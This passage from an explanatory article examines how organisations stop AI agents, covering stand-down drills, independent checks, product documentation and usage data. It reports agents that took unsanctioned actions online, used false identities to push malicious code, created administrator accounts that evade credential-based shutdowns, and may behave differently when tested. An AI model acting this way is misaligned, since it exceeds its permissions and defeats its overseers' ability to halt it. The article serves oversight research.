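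Stopping an agent may also leave its earlier instructions in force. In an example from Gulf News, someone stops an agent after it has passed a payment instruction to another system. The payment may still go through, and staff could think the danger is over because the screen shows no activity. They have to check whether the payment is pending, completed or can still be cancelled. A provenance record can show them where the instruction went, but whether they can cancel it depends on the receiving system.

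The ThoughtSpot executive argues in TechRadar that a shutdown power wouldn't have prevented two groups of incidents in 2026. In one, Anthropic's models reached live systems after a faulty test set-up left them connected to the internet. In the other, researchers attributed more than 2,000 malicious packages on the software registry RubyGems to a swarm of OpenAI agents. The argument is probably right about the first harmful action in each group, but it is less convincing about the RubyGems packages as a whole, because stopping the agents after the first hundred could have prevented most of the rest. Limiting network access beforehand would have been better still, and a developer can do that while also keeping a shutdown power.

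### Rehearsing the stop

Organisations can find out some of this before an emergency by running what Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls a stand-down drill. Someone orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. Agents that normally work in a team have to be tested together, because one may have passed work to another.

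A stop drill succeeds only if the software around the agent's model reliably refuses every tool call, whatever the model says about stopping.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a drill for broadband operators. An employee gives a test agent several harmless, simulated changes to make, including a message to a supplier and a queued account update. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. An independent check must then establish whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, any delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

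The results might look like this, with invented times and an order to stop at 10:05:00.

| What should stop | Operator's screen | Independent check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Stopped | No tool calls after 10:05:01 | Pass |
| Its credentials | Revoked | A test login fails at 10:05:20 | Pass |
| The message to the supplier | Cancelled | The test mailbox stays empty | Pass |
| The queued account update | Cancelled | The test account changes at 10:07 | Fail |
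| The task passed to a second agent | Not shown | Tool calls continue until 10:12 | Fail |

Anyone who trusted the screen would have thought that all the work had ended within seconds. The independent records show two failures, which engineers can repair before the agent gets access to real accounts. Here a good record directly improves control, because engineers can use it to check whether a stop command reaches everything it should, including work the operator didn't know about.

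Tsipursky also suggests giving the agent credentials that expire when a maintenance period ends. The agent then loses its access even if nobody orders a stop, which limits how long an unnoticed error can continue.

The drill can also show what a shutdown would disrupt. Staff could spend an hour processing orders without the agent and see which services fail. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on defence systems, argues that operators should prove they can maintain essential functions after withdrawing the AI's authority. This answers part of the objection about dependent services, but not the objection about copies that other people run, because an organisation can't rehearse a shutdown on computers it doesn't control.

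An incident last July gives some idea of how quickly AI agents can be stopped. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to persuade its maintainer, who refused. The institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review.

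That was much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July, which took more than five and a half hours. But the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and its exercise was much smaller. The hour is also counted from detection, so it doesn't include any time the agents had already spent acting outside their task.

A successful drill with a cooperative agent is limited evidence about one that tries to keep its access. OpenAI's agents had created administrator accounts, which a drill based on a list of known credentials would have missed. An agent may also recognise the test and behave differently, as ASD's ACSC and the other agencies warn. Organisations can reduce this problem by using controls outside the agent to cut off its access, and by having testers hide extra accounts or delegated tasks for the operators to find. The organisations still won't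 know whether they have thought of every route a capable agent might use.

### What products offer and what people use

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 prominent agents, using their public documentation and correspondence with their developers. Twelve of the 30 offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they had reached a limit. For many business products, the documentation did not make clear whether customers could follow the individual steps of a run. An investigator would need those steps to find out what an agent did, since a usage limit notice shows only that it was heavily used.

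Most of the products documented some way to stop an agent. The Index names four that didn't, although they could act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the automations that users build with n8n. On some business platforms, the only documented options were to stop all agents or withdraw the whole deployment. An employee who suspects one agent may hesitate to stop them all, especially if the others are doing useful work.

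These findings concern documentation at the end of 2025. A product could have a stop function that its developer hadn't described, and a documented function might fail in a drill. Developers may also have added controls since then. The Index is therefore better evidence of what customers could learn before choosing a product than of how many agents anyone could stop.

In a survey by Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, 60 per cent of organisations that use AI could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent, and 33 per cent lacked audit trails good enough to serve as evidence. The answers were self-reported, and Kiteworks profits when companies worry about such gaps. With those reservations, the survey suggests that organisations more often have a usable record than a quick way to stop an agent.

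Anthropic has published more direct evidence of how people use these controls, though it too was studying its own products. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent carry out all its actions without individual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

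Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. A turn is the work an agent does between one message from its user and the next. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop checking every step as they gain experience, and instead watch the work and intervene when something looks wrong. That seems plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely.

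This way of working may be reasonable for a program that an engineer can restore to an earlier version, but it is much riskier for sending emails.

When Claude Code did ask for permission, users approved 93 per cent of its requests, according to a separate Anthropic post. Most of those requests were probably harmless, and a careful reader would have approved them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users weren't paying attention. But people can also approve without checking, as Citigroup's trader apparently did when dismissing 646 warnings with one click. A better test of attention would mix a few simulated, clearly harmful requests with the ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users approved.

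Anthropic also used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls that its customers' agents had made. About 73 per cent of the calls appeared to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Anthropic's examples of irreversible actions included an email to a customer.

At that rate, an agent that made 10,000 tool calls would take about 80 irreversible actions. A person could read 80 requests with some care, but probably not 10,000. This is a good argument for a gate that asks for approval only when an action can't be undone. To recognise those actions correctly, the gate would need information that a single tool call may not contain, such as whether a deleted file has a backup.
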